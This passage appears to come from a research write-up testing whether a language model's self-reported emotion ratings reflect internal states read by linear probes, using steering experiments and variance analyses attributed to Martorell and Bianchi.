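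Steering along the probe's direction while asking the question moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. This looks promising by Lindsey's grounding criterion, because changing the state changed the report. But without steering, the ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading of the model's previous response. That reading explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, even in the combinations with a significant positive link. A reading taken at the start of the answer, after the question, explained 13.6%.

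Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe's reading at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with its reading at the same point in the original conversation, where the user had sent an ordinary message instead. The rating question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response, which doesn't mention feelings, shifted it just as much, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about the state being rated.

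The ratings weren't specific to one state, either. The rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A researcher who steered only along the "happy" direction and saw the happiness rating rise would miss this.

The probes may detect the emotional tone of the text rather than a separate state of the model. At the start of the answer, they may also partly read the number the model is about to give, just as a late swap at the final token transfers a finished answer. The 13.6% would then look more like self-knowledge than it is.

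When a picture of a cube comes before the question, the question can't change the visual tokens, only how the model uses them. In the conversations, too, the rating question didn't change the activations for the previous response, so the model could in principle have used them. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it did. Researchers could test this directly by steering only that earlier response and, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, removing the vector before asking the question.
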